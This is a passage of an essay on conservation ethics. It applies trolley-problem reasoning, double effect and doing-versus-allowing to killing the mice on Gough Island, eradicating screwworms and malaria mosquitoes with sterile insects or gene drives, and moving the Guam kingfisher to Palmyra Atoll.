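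Preston suggested in 2011, in a passage that Freiman quotes, that geoengineering might be a way for polluters to make amends. He argued that they have already done the moral damage by failing to cut their emissions, and that they might be trying to repair it rather than adding another wrong. This fits Unruh's view that people owe special help to those they have endangered. But a driver who has injured a pedestrian should pay for her treatment, not choose her operation. If large emitters want injection to count as amends, the people they have harmed should have a say in whether it happens. Some of them might prefer faster emission cuts, or money to adapt.

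## Killing introduced predators to save native species

Conservationists who kill introduced predators on islands are trying to repair damage that people did, as governments would be if they cooled the planet, though on a smaller scale. Sailors probably carried house mice to Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, in the nineteenth century, according to BBC News' *Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice*. The mice now eat the chicks of albatrosses and other seabirds, and in 2021 conservationists tried to poison every mouse on the island. This plan could work only if the mice died, whereas a flood diversion works just as well if nobody is in the water's path.

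### The mice of Gough and Marion

Gough covers 6,500 hectares, and 22 species of seabird breed there. The mice mostly eat seeds, plants and invertebrates. When they become numerous and food runs short, they also eat eggs and chicks, and lately adult birds. *Consequences Matter* (Johnson, Adams and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the mice kill nearly two million chicks a year. The number of Tristan albatrosses fell from 9,795 to 7,752 between 2004 and 2021, according to Hakai Magazine's *Population’s Hidden Decline Is More Bad News for Critically Endangered Albatrosses*. Researchers had missed the decline because they counted birds on nests, while at least 70 per cent of the population was at sea.

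Between June and August 2021, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, and its partners spread poisoned bait over the island by helicopter. They had to kill every mouse, because mice can breed at eight weeks old and usually have six or more young at a time. In December, three months after the team had left, monitors who had stayed behind found a live mouse. Mice may have survived because slugs ate too much of the bait.

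The attempt had still killed most of the mice, and the birds bred far more successfully. RSPB's *Phenomenal seabird breeding success on Gough Island* reports that 82 per cent of breeding attempts by MacGillivray's prions, small seabirds that nest underground, succeeded in 2022, up from an average of 6 per cent. The rate for grey petrels rose from 30 to 75 per cent. For the first time this century, more than 1,000 Tristan albatross chicks fledged.

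This respite may not last. RSPB's *MacGillivray's Prions* (2023) describes the first mouse attack on a Gough chick recorded on camera since the operation. Prion chicks fledged from 34 of 54 monitored nests that season, or 63 per cent. In early 2024 the rate seemed to be heading back toward 80 per cent, according to the newsletter *The Gough Island Review*. RSPB intends to try again to remove the mice. Failed eradications like this one are unusual. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (2022), Spatz, Holmes and colleagues found that 88 per cent of 1,227 completed attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from islands had succeeded.

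South Africa has the same problem on sub-Antarctic Marion Island. In 1949 people put five cats ashore to control mice that sealers had left behind, but the cats' descendants hunted seabirds in their burrows (*In 1949, five cats were put ashore on sub-Antarctic Marion Island*, 2026). A shooting and trapping campaign took 14,725 person-hours, and trappers caught the last cat in 1991. The mice remained, and they now threaten 19 bird species there, according to Polar Journal.

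The Mouse-Free Marion Project plans to drop some 600 tons of poisoned bait. It once hoped to start in 2026, but *An update on the Mouse-Free Marion (MFM) Project* (Wolfaardt and Makhado, 2026) gives a new target of 2029. The project has secured about 60 per cent of the money it needs, and the new date depends on getting the rest and the permits. A 975-hectare trial should come first, in 2027. In a smaller trial in May 2025, mice ate the bait readily but did not disappear from the area, probably because others moved in.

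*How did Wandering Albatrosses fare on Marion Island*, published by the secretariat of the Agreement on the Conservation of Albatrosses and Petrels (ACAP), reports that the birds' breeding success in 2025 was the second highest in a decade. Marion's albatrosses therefore do not seem about to die out, and the planners have some time to test the bait, although mouse attacks on adult albatrosses have spread across the island.

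### The birds that eat the poison

Bait dropped from a helicopter also reaches animals it isn't meant to kill. On Gough, the planners worried most that two native land birds, the Gough moorhen and the Gough bunting, might eat the bait or other poisoned animals. Many of the seabirds would be away at sea. *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation* reports that keepers took 84 moorhens into captivity from a population of 3,500 to 4,250 pairs, and 100 buntings from a population of 1,041 to 1,889 birds. Plenty of wild buntings survived the poison. The wild moorhens suffered heavy losses, as the planners had expected, and monitors had recorded no breeding by the time of the review.

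The Gough moorhen is not close to extinction, because people took some to the neighbouring island of Tristan da Cunha in 1956. Marshall, Moloney and colleagues estimate in *The spread and status of the Gough Moorhen Gallinula comeri* (2025) that about 41,500 now live there.

Holding native birds in captivity during poisoning has protected them well in some places and badly in others. On Lord Howe Island, off Australia, keepers held at least 85 per cent of the woodhens while rats were poisoned in 2019, and a later survey found 778 woodhens, nearly four times as many as before. On Pinzón, in the Galápagos, keepers released 60 hawks about two weeks after the last bait drop, and at least 22 died after eating lizards that still contained the poison.

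The doctrine of double effect treats the moorhens' deaths more leniently than the mice's because the planners intended only the mice to die. But most people condemn making the gas in Foot's hospital case, even though the death there is also a side effect. The bait resembles the gas because it was a new threat, and the moorhens it killed were not endangering the seabirds. The planners could reply that they kept enough moorhens safe to help the population recover. That is a good answer for anyone who cares mainly about the species, but it doesn't justify the deaths of the individual birds left outside.

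### A trolley problem for conservation

In *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation*, Latombe, Arbieu and colleagues (2025) adapt the trolley problem to help people who disagree about such operations find out why. In their basic case, a lake is drying out and its many beavers cannot move elsewhere. A hydrologist proposes to save them by diverting a river, but a smaller population of beavers that depends on the river would then die. All the beavers belong to the same species, and lack of water will kill one group or the other. The case is therefore very close to the bystander's switch, and it is a clearer example of redirecting a drought than most droughts that solar geoengineering might cause.

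Latombe and colleagues then change one feature at a time, starting with the numbers on each track. They suggest that numbers should not matter to a deontologist, which is true only of absolutists. A moderate whose harm weight, w, is 5 would refuse to kill one animal to save three, but would kill one to save ten. People who value species more than individuals may care about what share of a species is at stake. Killing every mouse on Gough would barely affect house mice as a species, unlike using a genetic method designed to eradicate a species worldwide. Gough is the world's main stronghold of MacGillivray's prion, so losing the prions there could be disastrous for the species.

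In other variations, the tracks hold different species, which people may value for their rarity, their capacity to suffer or their charm. Some animals may face injury and others death, or the victims may be far away or not yet born. To represent uncertainty, the tracks can branch at random or hold an unknown number of animals. A manager might then choose the option with the least severe worst case, the best average outcome or the best possible outcome. These rules can conflict on Gough. Someone trying to avoid the worst outcome might leave the island alone, because a failed attempt can kill moorhens and still leave mice to eat chicks. Someone who wanted the best average outcome would probably try, given how often eradications succeed.

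Latombe and colleagues adapt the trolley problem to introduced species by putting the introduced animal inside the trolley, where its weight sets the trolley rolling toward native animals. In one version, a person can pull a lever that sends the trolley down a path where the animal inside will die, which represents changing the environment in a way that helps native species and harms the introduced one. In the other, a person can stop the trolley by pressing a button that kills the animal directly, which represents trapping, shooting or poisoning. Someone who would pull the lever but not press the button objects to direct killing, while someone who would do neither must have another reason, such as believing that the animal has a right to life.

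This exercise could help in disputes like the one over North American grey squirrels in Italy, where activists went to court to stop officials from killing them to protect native red squirrels. One side might discover that it objects to the method, and the other that it values red squirrels more than grey ones. Latombe and colleagues do not expect the exercise to produce agreement, and they suggest surveys of how people respond to the variations.

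They also concede that the metaphor is crude. A runaway trolley is an emergency, whereas conservationists often plan for years, as they are doing on Marion, or try to prevent a problem before it starts. Managers can usually combine several measures. A species or an ecosystem is also harder to picture on a track than an animal is, and comparing harm to a species or ecosystem with harm to an animal is harder still. The trolley cases leave out whether people should be managing nature at all, which some people care about more than they care about the numbers.

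### Removing a threat or using a victim

Latombe and colleagues liken the button to the footbridge case, except that the animal in the trolley is what endangers the others. This difference matters more than the resemblance.

Quinn divided intended harm into two kinds. In what he called opportunistic agency, someone harms a victim to benefit from the victim's presence, as in the footbridge case. In eliminative agency, someone harms a victim to remove an obstacle or danger that the victim presents. Quinn thought opportunistic harm was harder to justify because it treats the victim as available for the agent's purposes, whereas an agent who removes a danger gains nothing from the victim's presence.

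Thomson's test of imagining that the victim vanishes shows the difference. If the heavy man vanished, the five people on the track would die, but if the mice vanished from Gough, the seabirds would be safer and nobody would need to drop poison.

Trophy hunting is much more like the footbridge case. Its defenders argue that the fee for shooting one lion can pay to protect many other animals. The lion poses no threat to those animals, and without it there would be no fee. A manager who sells the permit may feel less responsible than one who fires the gun, but the plan uses the lion either way. The table applies Thomson's test to the animals discussed so far.

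| Victims | Why they die | If they vanished beforehand | Closest trolley case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice on Gough | They endanger the seabirds | Nobody would need to act | The animal inside the trolley |
| Moorhens on Gough | They eat the poison | The plan would work just as well | Hospital gas |
| Beavers on the river | They lose their water | The plan would work just as well | Switch |
| A lion that a hunter pays to shoot | Its death brings in money | There would be no money | Footbridge |

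Quinn's distinction makes killing the mice easier to justify than killing the lion, but it does not settle whether killing them is right. The mice are blameless. In Foot's example of the cavers, the man stuck in the exit is only an obstacle to the others' escape, yet many people would hesitate to dynamite him.

Being a threat is not enough to justify killing an animal either. Skuas, large native seabirds, also eat other seabirds, but conservationists consider it a harm when poison kills skuas. The difference must be that people brought the mice, or that the birds cannot withstand the losses the mice cause. The second reason is stronger. Johnson and colleagues, who defend killing for conservation, agree that nobody should kill animals merely because they are not native. On the Anacapa Islands, off California, crews poisoned introduced rats but kept hundreds of native deer mice in captivity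 to protect them from the poison.

### Do people apply different rules to animals?

The philosopher Robert Nozick described, without fully endorsing, a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, one may sacrifice an animal whenever this does more good than harm overall, but constraints protect people from similar treatment. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) used ten studies with 4,662 participants to test whether most people think this way.

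In one study, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect ten healthy individuals who would otherwise have lived. Each participant read about either humans or one kind of animal, and rated the plan from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). They also stated how many individuals the plan would have to save to justify harming ten, or that no number would be enough. The table gives the results for humans and four of the five animals.

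| Victims and beneficiaries | Average rating | Said no number would be enough | Median number to save, among those who gave one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

The last column implies a w of 10 for humans and 5 for the animals. If people followed Nozick's slogan, w would be 1 for animals, and everyone would say that saving some number of pigs could justify harming ten. Caviola and colleagues concluded that people apply the same sort of constraint to animals as to humans, but apply it more weakly the less they value the victim.

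Another study used zebras in the switch and footbridge cases. The 400 participants were more willing to sacrifice one zebra for five than one human for five. But they still rated pushing the zebra off the bridge (3.95) as worse than diverting the trolley onto it (5.03). People therefore care about how an animal dies as well as how many survive.

Caviola and colleagues explain the gap between humans and animals mainly by a weaker aversion to harming animals, partly because participants thought animals suffered less and had lower mental abilities. But the gap remained when the researchers described animals with a greater capacity for suffering or thought than some humans, and when participants felt closer to the animals. The researchers attribute the rest to speciesism, the tendency to value animals less because of their species. In a further study, 113 participants were much less averse to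 harming pigs than humans, but their wish to save as many as possible did not differ reliably between the two.

Philosophers disagree about what we owe animals. Kant thought that people have absolute worth because they are rational, and that cruelty to animals is wrong only because it may make us crueller to one another. Thomson did not think that animals have a claim against being killed, and thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five. The philosopher Tom Regan held that animals have rights much like those of humans, so it is wrong to sacrifice either for a greater good.

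Quinn bases constraints on a person's say over his own body. Nobody can consult a chicken, but nobody can consult a baby either, and most Western countries almost entirely forbid research that exposes children to more than minimal risk, however useful. Anyone who defends Nozick's slogan by appealing to reason or consent has to explain why babies get full protection. The graded view that most participants seem to hold avoids treating animals as mere numbers, but its defenders still need a better reason than species membership for giving a pig half the protection of a person.

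People may also object less to killing the mice on Gough than the experiments suggest. The ten healthy pigs in the vaccine story endanger nobody, and the researchers use them to learn something. On Quinn's account, using them this way is harder to justify than removing a threat. An experiment could test whether ordinary people agree by making the ten pigs the carriers of the virus.

### Compassion and its victims

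Compassionate conservationists, who include Arian Wallach and Marc Bekoff, think conservation has been too ready to sacrifice individual animals for species. Their principles are to do no harm, to treat individuals as important, to value each animal whether or not it is native or rare, and to seek peaceful coexistence. They rely on virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. A compassionate person, they argue, sees a mouse as an individual with a life of its own, whose value does not depend on where its ancestors came from. The poisons common in island eradications seriously harm each mouse by making it bleed internally, often over several days.

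Johnson and colleagues reply that refusing to kill also harms animals. Many of the two million chicks that mice eat on Gough each year probably suffer severely. They add that thousands of feral horses have starved in Australia because nobody culled them. Gentler methods can also do unexpected harm. In one case, farmers used guard dogs to protect livestock instead of killing predators, but the dogs and farmers together killed more of some predator species than before.

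Compassionate conservationists also invoke Kant's rule against treating others merely as a means. Johnson and colleagues answer that people who try to minimise an animal's suffering are not treating it merely as a means. This answer is weak, because Thomson's surgeon would still be using the young man even if he anaesthetised him. Quinn's better answer is that the people poisoning the mice are not using them at all.

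The chick deaths alone do not refute compassionate conservation, since its supporters can say that killing a mouse is worse than letting it kill a chick. Whether they should accept the poisoning depends on how much worse. Suppose the poison killed a million mice and 8,000 moorhens on Gough, and each good season saved two million chicks. If every animal counts equally, the ratio of harm prevented to harm done is about 2 after one season, 6 after three and 20 after ten. Someone who considers doing harm five times as bad as allowing it (a w of 5) would accept the operation if it protected the birds for three seasons, but not for two. The prions have had about three good seasons since 2021, so even the failed attempt might be acceptable by this standard.

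This is a generous estimate, because some mice survived and many fledglings die at sea. It also depends on whether to count mice that would have been born without the operation. If preventing a birth were as bad as killing, removing mice for ten years would be as bad as killing many millions of them. Few people believe preventing a birth is that bad, and many of those mice would have gone hungry. But someone who thinks killing is never acceptable would object to killing even one mouse to save the albatross.

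Johnson and colleagues report that Wallach finds all killing for conservation unacceptable. Cantens (2024), in *Currents in Conservation*, interprets the movement more flexibly, treating "do no harm" as a guiding principle that good judgment may sometimes override. On this reading, a compassionate person could decide to kill the mice to save a species, while believing that this wrongs the mice and grieving for them. Svoboda expects similar regret of geoengineers.

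Critics object that such a person would end up making the same choices as any other conservationist. Cantens replies that compassion matters even when it doesn't change the decision, and that it often changes what people notice and how they act. That seems right about the details of an eradication, since someone who took each death seriously would look for a faster poison, refuse to start without a good chance of success, and ask whether keepers could have cared for more than 84 moorhens.

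## Eradicating screwworms and malaria mosquitoes

Conservationists tried to poison every mouse on Gough, but they didn't intend to eliminate house mice worldwide. Some scientists do want to eliminate an entire species, the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living animals. Genetic methods might also one day wipe out some of the mosquito species that spread malaria in Africa. Leaving these insects alone allows large, certain and continuing harm, but eradicating them would mean deliberately causing an extinction that nobody could easily undo.

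### How sterile flies cleared North America

A screwworm fly lays its eggs in a wound or on moist tissue such as the lining of the nose. The larvae burrow into the flesh, and the growing wound attracts more flies and bacteria. The usual cause of death is sepsis. An infestation can kill a healthy steer within weeks, according to The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*. Infestations occasionally kill people too.

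Female screwworm flies mate only once, as Gibson (2026) explains in *Mosquitoes, Screwworms, and Revisiting the Problem of Control*. Scientists exploit this by rearing flies in huge numbers, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them from planes. A wild female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring.

Suppose an area has a million wild males, and the population would grow fivefold each generation without intervention. Planes release nine million sterile males per generation, which compete for females as well as the wild ones do. Only one female in ten then mates with a fertile male, so the population halves. The next release outnumbers the remaining wild males by 18 to one, and their number falls to about 132,000. Further releases of the same size reduce it to about 9,500, then 50, then none. But with only three million sterile males per generation, a quarter of the females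 would breed and the population would still grow by 25 per cent.

The screwworm was eradicated from the United States in 1966, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026). The United States and its partners then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and kept it out by continuing to release sterile flies at a barrier in Panama. The barrier began to fail in 2023. Experts cited in the article blame more livestock in the old buffer zones, more movement of animals and people through the region, and sterile males that had become less attractive to females.

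In June 2026 officials confirmed the first screwworm case in Texas in 60 years (Simpson and Garcia, 2026, *Screwworm is in Texas. Here is what to know*). Politicians of both parties agreed that the country was producing far too few sterile flies (Birenbaum, 2026, *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*). By 12 November there were 128 confirmed cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas*).

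*Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes better methods. One uses a modified strain whose female larvae die unless they get the antibiotic tetracycline. Factories using this strain can release only males, which costs less and leaves the males fitter, because males need less radiation. If scientists skipped the radiation, the released males would pass the female-killing trait to their young. The trait would fade after a few generations, though a gene drive could prevent that.

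### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. In one common design, a gene drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at the spot where the drive is missing. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into that spot. This happens in the cells that form eggs and sperm, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive.

If p is the share of chromosomes without the drive, and the copying always works, that share is p² in the next generation. A drive that starts on 1 per cent of chromosomes would then reach 28 per cent after five generations and 92 per cent after eight, while an ordinary gene would stay at about 1 per cent.

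This assumes that the drive does not reduce its carriers' survival or reproduction, but such a drive would not remove any insects. To suppress a population, the drive has to damage reproduction, for example by preventing one sex from developing, and the damage slows its spread. Some insects may also have mutations that stop the enzyme from cutting. Even so, a drive wiped out small captive populations of mosquitoes in eight to 12 generations, according to Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*. Other drives would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit malaria.

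Sterile flies work only while people keep releasing enough of them. A gene drive could keep working with no further effort, which makes it affordable for poor countries but also hard to stop.

### Malaria and the stalled field work

Malaria caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). About 95 per cent of the deaths were in WHO's African region, mostly among children under five. Better nets, vaccines and other tools prevented a further million deaths that year, but cases still rose by about 9 million. Both the parasites and the mosquitoes are becoming harder to kill with existing drugs and insecticides.

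Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos* describes what happened to Target Malaria, a research consortium that had spent years preparing for trials in Burkina Faso. In August 2025, the consortium released a small number of mosquitoes there that were modified to produce mostly male offspring but carried no gene drive. The national authorities ordered it to suspend its activities, even though it had biosafety and environmental approval and the local community's agreement.

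In Uganda, the consortium is working with strains that have no gene drive, and it has no current plans for releases. Scientists in Tanzania, working with Imperial College London, have developed mosquitoes that block malaria parasites and could carry a drive, but have tested them only in containment. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with researchers from the University of California.

In 2018, an African Union panel called gene-drive mosquitoes a promising option, and African ministers later endorsed its recommendation, according to an article published by Unitaid. WHO and the African Union's development agency have issued guidance on testing modified mosquitoes. But the journalist Samwel Doe Ouma writes that many countries still have gaps in their own rules.

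Without gene drives, Burkina Faso cut its reported malaria deaths from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). A government that refuses gene drives may therefore still be fighting malaria by other means, unlike a bystander who leaves the trolley's switch alone. The drop doesn't show that the suspension was right, because a gene drive could not have saved anyone so soon. South Africa is preparing another alternative, the release of sterile males of *Anopheles arabiensis*, a mosquito that escapes nets and indoor spraying because it bites and rests outdoors. Scientists have worked on this for a decade, according to Wits University's *The future of malaria control is … more mosquitoes?* (2026).

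### When is deliberate extinction acceptable?

In 2024, Kaebnick and colleagues, a group of 19 ethicists, biologists and social scientists, met to discuss whether people may ever wipe out a species by altering its genes. They concluded that this might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. Texas A&M University's *Study finds ethical justification to eradicate certain harmful species* lists their conditions. The species must cause severe suffering or death that people cannot otherwise prevent, and must not be vital to its ecosystem. Genetic methods must work better than older ones and carry a negligible risk of unintended results, and the people most affected must take part in the decision. Economic interest alone would not justify eradication.

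Most of the group thought the screwworm met this standard, and the suffering it causes domestic animals moved them most. Releasing conventional sterile flies across South America, where the screwworm still lives, would probably cost too much, and its return to Central America suggested that only complete eradication would last.

The group did not accept the extinction of *Anopheles gambiae*, a group of closely related mosquito species, although malaria causes far more human suffering than screwworms do. The mosquitoes only carry *Plasmodium*, the single-celled parasite that causes malaria, and people can fight the parasite with vaccines, nets, health care and perhaps a gene drive that stops mosquitoes from carrying it. The group allowed that some places in Africa might need gene drives to suppress mosquitoes for a time. It was stricter about the rats and mice that threaten island birds, and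 ruled out any drive with more than a negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide.

The Hastings Center essay argues that only eliminating the screwworm could relieve the suffering it causes, whereas malaria has another remedy. This overstates the contrast. Sterile flies protected North American cattle for decades while screwworms survived in South America, and malaria still kills 610,000 people each year despite the other remedies. Both problems have an alternative to eradication that works in part, as long as someone keeps paying for it.

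A better reason to treat the two insects differently is that malaria can die out while its mosquitoes survive. The parasite has to pass back and forth between mosquitoes and people. If mosquito numbers stay low enough for long enough, and doctors treat infected people, transmission stops, and the mosquitoes can then return without bringing the disease. Screwworms cause the harm themselves, so it resumes if they return. Temporary suppression might therefore achieve nearly everything that extinction would against malaria, but it could never do so against the screwworm.

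Ending malaria everywhere would also make the parasite that causes it extinct. Kaebnick and colleagues thought this extinction easier to justify, but wondered whether their verdicts partly reflected a dislike of parasites. Western conservationists often maintain that all species have equal value in themselves, whatever people feel about them, yet hardly anyone would value *Plasmodium* as highly as a mosquito, let alone an albatross. This doubt does not undermine the group's position on the mosquito. Ending malaria for good will make the parasite extinct whatever the method, so sparing the mosquito means one fewer extinction, even if every species counts the same.

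### What would eradication harm?

How much the doctrine of doing and allowing matters here depends on whether the harm falls on individual insects, a species or an ecosystem.

| What eradication might harm | Screwworm | *Anopheles gambiae* |
|---|---|---|
| Individual insects | Most of the missing flies would never exist, though some methods kill female larvae | Most of the missing mosquitoes would never exist |
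| The species | Extinct in the wild | Extinct in the wild if suppression goes too far |
| The ecosystem | No large effects known where the fly has gone | A closely related species would probably fill the gap |

Individual insects have the weakest claim against eradication. Sterile males and gene drives work mainly by preventing births, which is not much like killing. Someone who gives moral weight to each insect should find these methods far easier to accept than insecticide, which kills living insects of many species.

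It is harder to say whether ending a species wrongs it. A Prindle Institute article summarises the philosopher Paul Taylor's view that a species is only a class, and that inherent worth belongs to the individual organisms in it. On this view, losing the last thousand screwworms is no more regrettable than losing any other thousand. Many conservationists disagree. But even if a species has value of its own, the usual arguments for the doctrine don't apply to it. Quinn and Woollard defended constraints on harming as a way to protect a person's say over his body and belongings, and a species has no such say.

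If what matters is that a species continues to exist, it should matter equally whether a volcano or people threaten it. The harm weight, w, for extinction would then be close to 1. People who find deliberate extinction much worse than natural extinction must have some further reason.

Gibson agrees that the screwworm is about the best candidate for eradication anyone could find, but he still hesitates. He borrows from the philosopher Michael Sandel the worry that modern technology can express a "drive to mastery", a wish to remake the world to suit our preferences. He thinks getting rid of a flesh-eating parasite may improve the world, but a world in which people are comfortable deciding which species deserve to exist may be worse. This objection to what people might become seems a good reason for setting strict conditions and keeping a captive colony, which the definition of extinction used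 by Kaebnick and colleagues would allow, but a weaker reason for letting screwworms keep infesting cattle.

The objection also applies to releasing sterile flies, which the public has hardly ever resisted, even though the radiation scrambles the flies' genes. Kaebnick and colleagues point out that scientists choose the dose to damage the genome just enough, so they intend the result as much as a genetic engineer does. If driving screwworms out of a continent with irradiated flies was acceptable, it is hard to see why a more precise change with the same aim would be more arrogant. The persistence of gene drives is a better reason for caution than the fact that they alter genes.

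The doctrine has most force against harm to the ecosystem, because that harm can reach people and animals who were in no danger. If wiping out *Anopheles gambiae* prevented half of all malaria deaths, or 305,000 a year, the ecological damage would have to kill 61,000 people a year before going ahead was wrong for someone with a w of 5. The known ecology of these mosquitoes gives little reason to expect that many deaths.

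But this compares extinction with doing nothing. If suppressing the mosquitoes locally for some years would prevent 300,000 of the same deaths, extinction would add only 5,000 to S, and the damage would rule it out if it killed just 1,000 people. The act-omission distinction doesn't make a strong case for either leaving malaria alone or eradicating the mosquito, because most of the benefit is available without extinction.

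Under the doctrine of double effect, a plan to eliminate the screwworm differs from a plan to suppress mosquitoes in one region because the first intends extinction and the second would only risk it. Kaebnick and colleagues call that risk very slight. In Quinn's terms, even the planned extinction would be eliminative, since the flies are themselves the danger and nobody benefits from their presence. Thomson's test is to imagine that something vanishes. If the malaria parasite vanished, nobody would have a serious reason to eradicate the mosquito.

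### Must people help animals in the wild?

Screwworms infest deer as well as cattle. By early November 2026, officials had confirmed a second wildlife infestation in Texas, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. New World screwworm cases climb sharply to 113* (2026). They probably miss most wild cases, because nobody checks deer for wounds the way ranchers check calves. A rancher who left a calf to be eaten alive would be cruel. Most people would not call a hiker cruel for walking past an infested deer, even though the deer suffers as much.

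Clare Palmer, who co-wrote the *Science* article with Kaebnick, defends this difference in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* (2015). She argues that animals capable of feeling matter morally, and that people may help them in the wild but normally have no duty to. In her view, a duty to assist depends on past involvement. People owe cattle care because they bred them, fenced them in and made them dependent, but they have no such history with most wild animals. The duty not to harm does not depend on past involvement, so it covers deer as well as cattle.

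Palmer's view involves more than a simple rule against harming. She notes that such a rule, applied to humans, would seem to imply no duty to rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond. She wants to keep that duty, and duties to distant people in need, without extending them to wild animals in general.

Catia Faria rejects Palmer's distinction. In *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance* (2015), she observes that most animals live in the wild, that nature causes many of their harms, and that people could prevent or ease some of this suffering. In *Relationality* (2023), a chapter of her book *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, she denies that duties to assist depend on earlier entanglement with the animals. On this view, a deer's pain gives people the same reason to help as a cow's. Jalagania, in *The Ethics of Wild Animal Suffering*, also concludes that people are required to intervene.

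The drowning child case supports Faria's view. A passer-by must pull the child out even if they are strangers and their societies have never had any contact, so past involvement cannot create that duty. It could still make a duty stronger, as it does for a parent, and this seems the most plausible view of the deer. People have some reason to spare the deer a horrible death, and a much stronger reason to protect the cattle they raise.

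People are also more involved in the present outbreak than Palmer's description of the wild suggests. If the experts are right, ranchers helped bring the fly north by moving livestock and raising cattle in the old buffer zones. Someone who moves infested cattle near a herd of deer has endangered the deer, and by Palmer's standard may owe them help. This reasoning would not apply to deer in a remote part of South America where the screwworm has always lived.

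Palmer's and Faria's views differ over these remote animals. Suppose screwworms survived only there, infesting nothing but wildlife, and one release could end them. Palmer's view might permit the release but would not require it. The suffering prevented could still count in S, because the formula S > wH tests whether an act is justified, not whether anyone must perform it. Faria's view would make the release a duty unless something outweighed it. Anyone who says people must refuse would have to hold that the species, or the wildness of the place, is worth more than all the animals the screwworms would go on killing, which few people would believe about a human disease.

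One common objection to Faria is that her reasoning also implies that people should stop wolves from eating deer. She can answer that the harm done by helping may outweigh the reason to help, as removing wolves could leave deer to multiply and starve. The same concern applies to screwworms, which may hold deer numbers down. If eradication spared 100 deer a year but 40 others starved as the herd grew, the net benefit would be 60 deer. It would be strange to multiply the 40 by a w of 5, though, because nobody thinks a vet who cures one deer has killed another that later starves.

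### Who may decide?

Kaebnick and colleagues think local people should usually have the main say over releases of modified organisms, because they have the most at stake and often know the place best. Outsiders also have a long record of ignoring them, especially in former colonies. Full extinction is different, since people far away can claim an interest in a species that nobody will see again. The group doesn't settle how to weigh that interest against the local one.

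In the vaccine experiments, the same child faced the disease and the side effects, so reluctance to vaccinate looked like a mistake. A village with malaria is in a partly similar position, because its people would face both the disease and many of the local risks of a release. But a gene drive can cross borders, and people in a neighbouring country with little malaria might share the ecological risk and get almost none of the benefit, which makes them more like the farmer below the spillway. Their objection deserves more weight than that of a distant campaigner who faces neither the disease nor the risk.

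By contrast, ranchers in Texas would gain lasting protection from a screwworm extinction that took place mainly in South America. South Americans regard the fly as one of the worst pests, and Uruguay has begun work toward eradication, so the extinction would not look like a harm imposed on them for the convenience of the United States.

If every country a gene drive might reach had to consent, a release would need permission but continued disease would not. The parents of children who will die of malaria next year have not consented to the disease continuing. Think Global Health criticizes campaigners for describing the dangers of gene drives vividly and the dangers of doing nothing hardly at all. Letting any one country veto a release would write the same imbalance into law, with much the same effect as an infinite w.

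The worst-affected country should not decide alone either, because its neighbours could not opt out. The choice of method can ease this conflict. Releasing sterile males, or males whose modification fades, poses little risk to other countries and can be stopped if something goes wrong, so a country's own people should be able to approve it by themselves. A gene drive built to spread without limit needs agreement across the region, and governments should have evidence from contained tests and limited releases before they ask for it. Think Global Health proposes that independent African-led teams run the trials, so that a mosquito's developers do not also judge whether it is ready.

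Burkina Faso shows that local consent may not be enough, even for a mosquito release that could not spread. The villagers had agreed and the regulators had approved, but the national authorities used their legal power to stop the work. A decision to stop needs justification as much as a decision to begin, so whether they used that power well depends partly on the reasons they could give to the families who will go on living with malaria.

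## Moving threatened species to new regions

Assisted colonisation moves a threatened species outside its native range to prevent its extinction. The moved species might harm those already living there, as introduced mice harmed the seabirds of Gough Island.

### The sihek on Palmyra Atoll

The sihek, or Guam kingfisher, once lived across most of Guam, in the western Pacific. In the mid-twentieth century the brown tree snake reached the island, probably hidden in cargo, and ate almost all the sihek. Conservationists took 29 of the last birds to zoos between 1984 and 1986, and by 1988 the species was extinct in the wild.

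The snakes are still on Guam, so sihek cannot yet return. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Establishment of a Nonessential Experimental Population* (2023), the rule that authorised a release elsewhere, explains why the agency did not keep all the birds in zoos. Breeding facilities were full, and sihek are hard to keep because they fight over territory. One model predicted that the captive population would fall below 100 by 2040 if breeding did not improve, and to 25 if breeding declined by 7 per cent. But if the average female produced 2.70 hatchlings a year instead of 2.54, zoos could sustain the species for 50 years and still supply birds for release. Moving some birds out of zoos would make room for more breeding.

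The agency chose Palmyra Atoll, about 5,900 kilometres east of Guam, which has no known predators of sihek. Conservationists released nine young birds there in 2024. All nine were alive 18 months later, according to *The Sihek Takes Flight Again at Palmyra Atoll*, a page by Colossal Foundation, one of the project's funders. Eight of the birds formed four pairs, and three pairs laid eggs (The Nature Conservancy, *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope at Palmyra Atoll*). Two pairs' eggs were infertile, which is common for first-time parents, according to National Aviary's *Guam Kingfishers*. Cincinnati Zoo's *Zoo Population Gives Extinct-in-the-Wild Birds a Chance* reports that no chicks had hatched. Conservationists have picked five more birds for a second release but have not announced a date (Villellas, 2026, *One of fewer than 130 Guam kingfishers left on Earth*).

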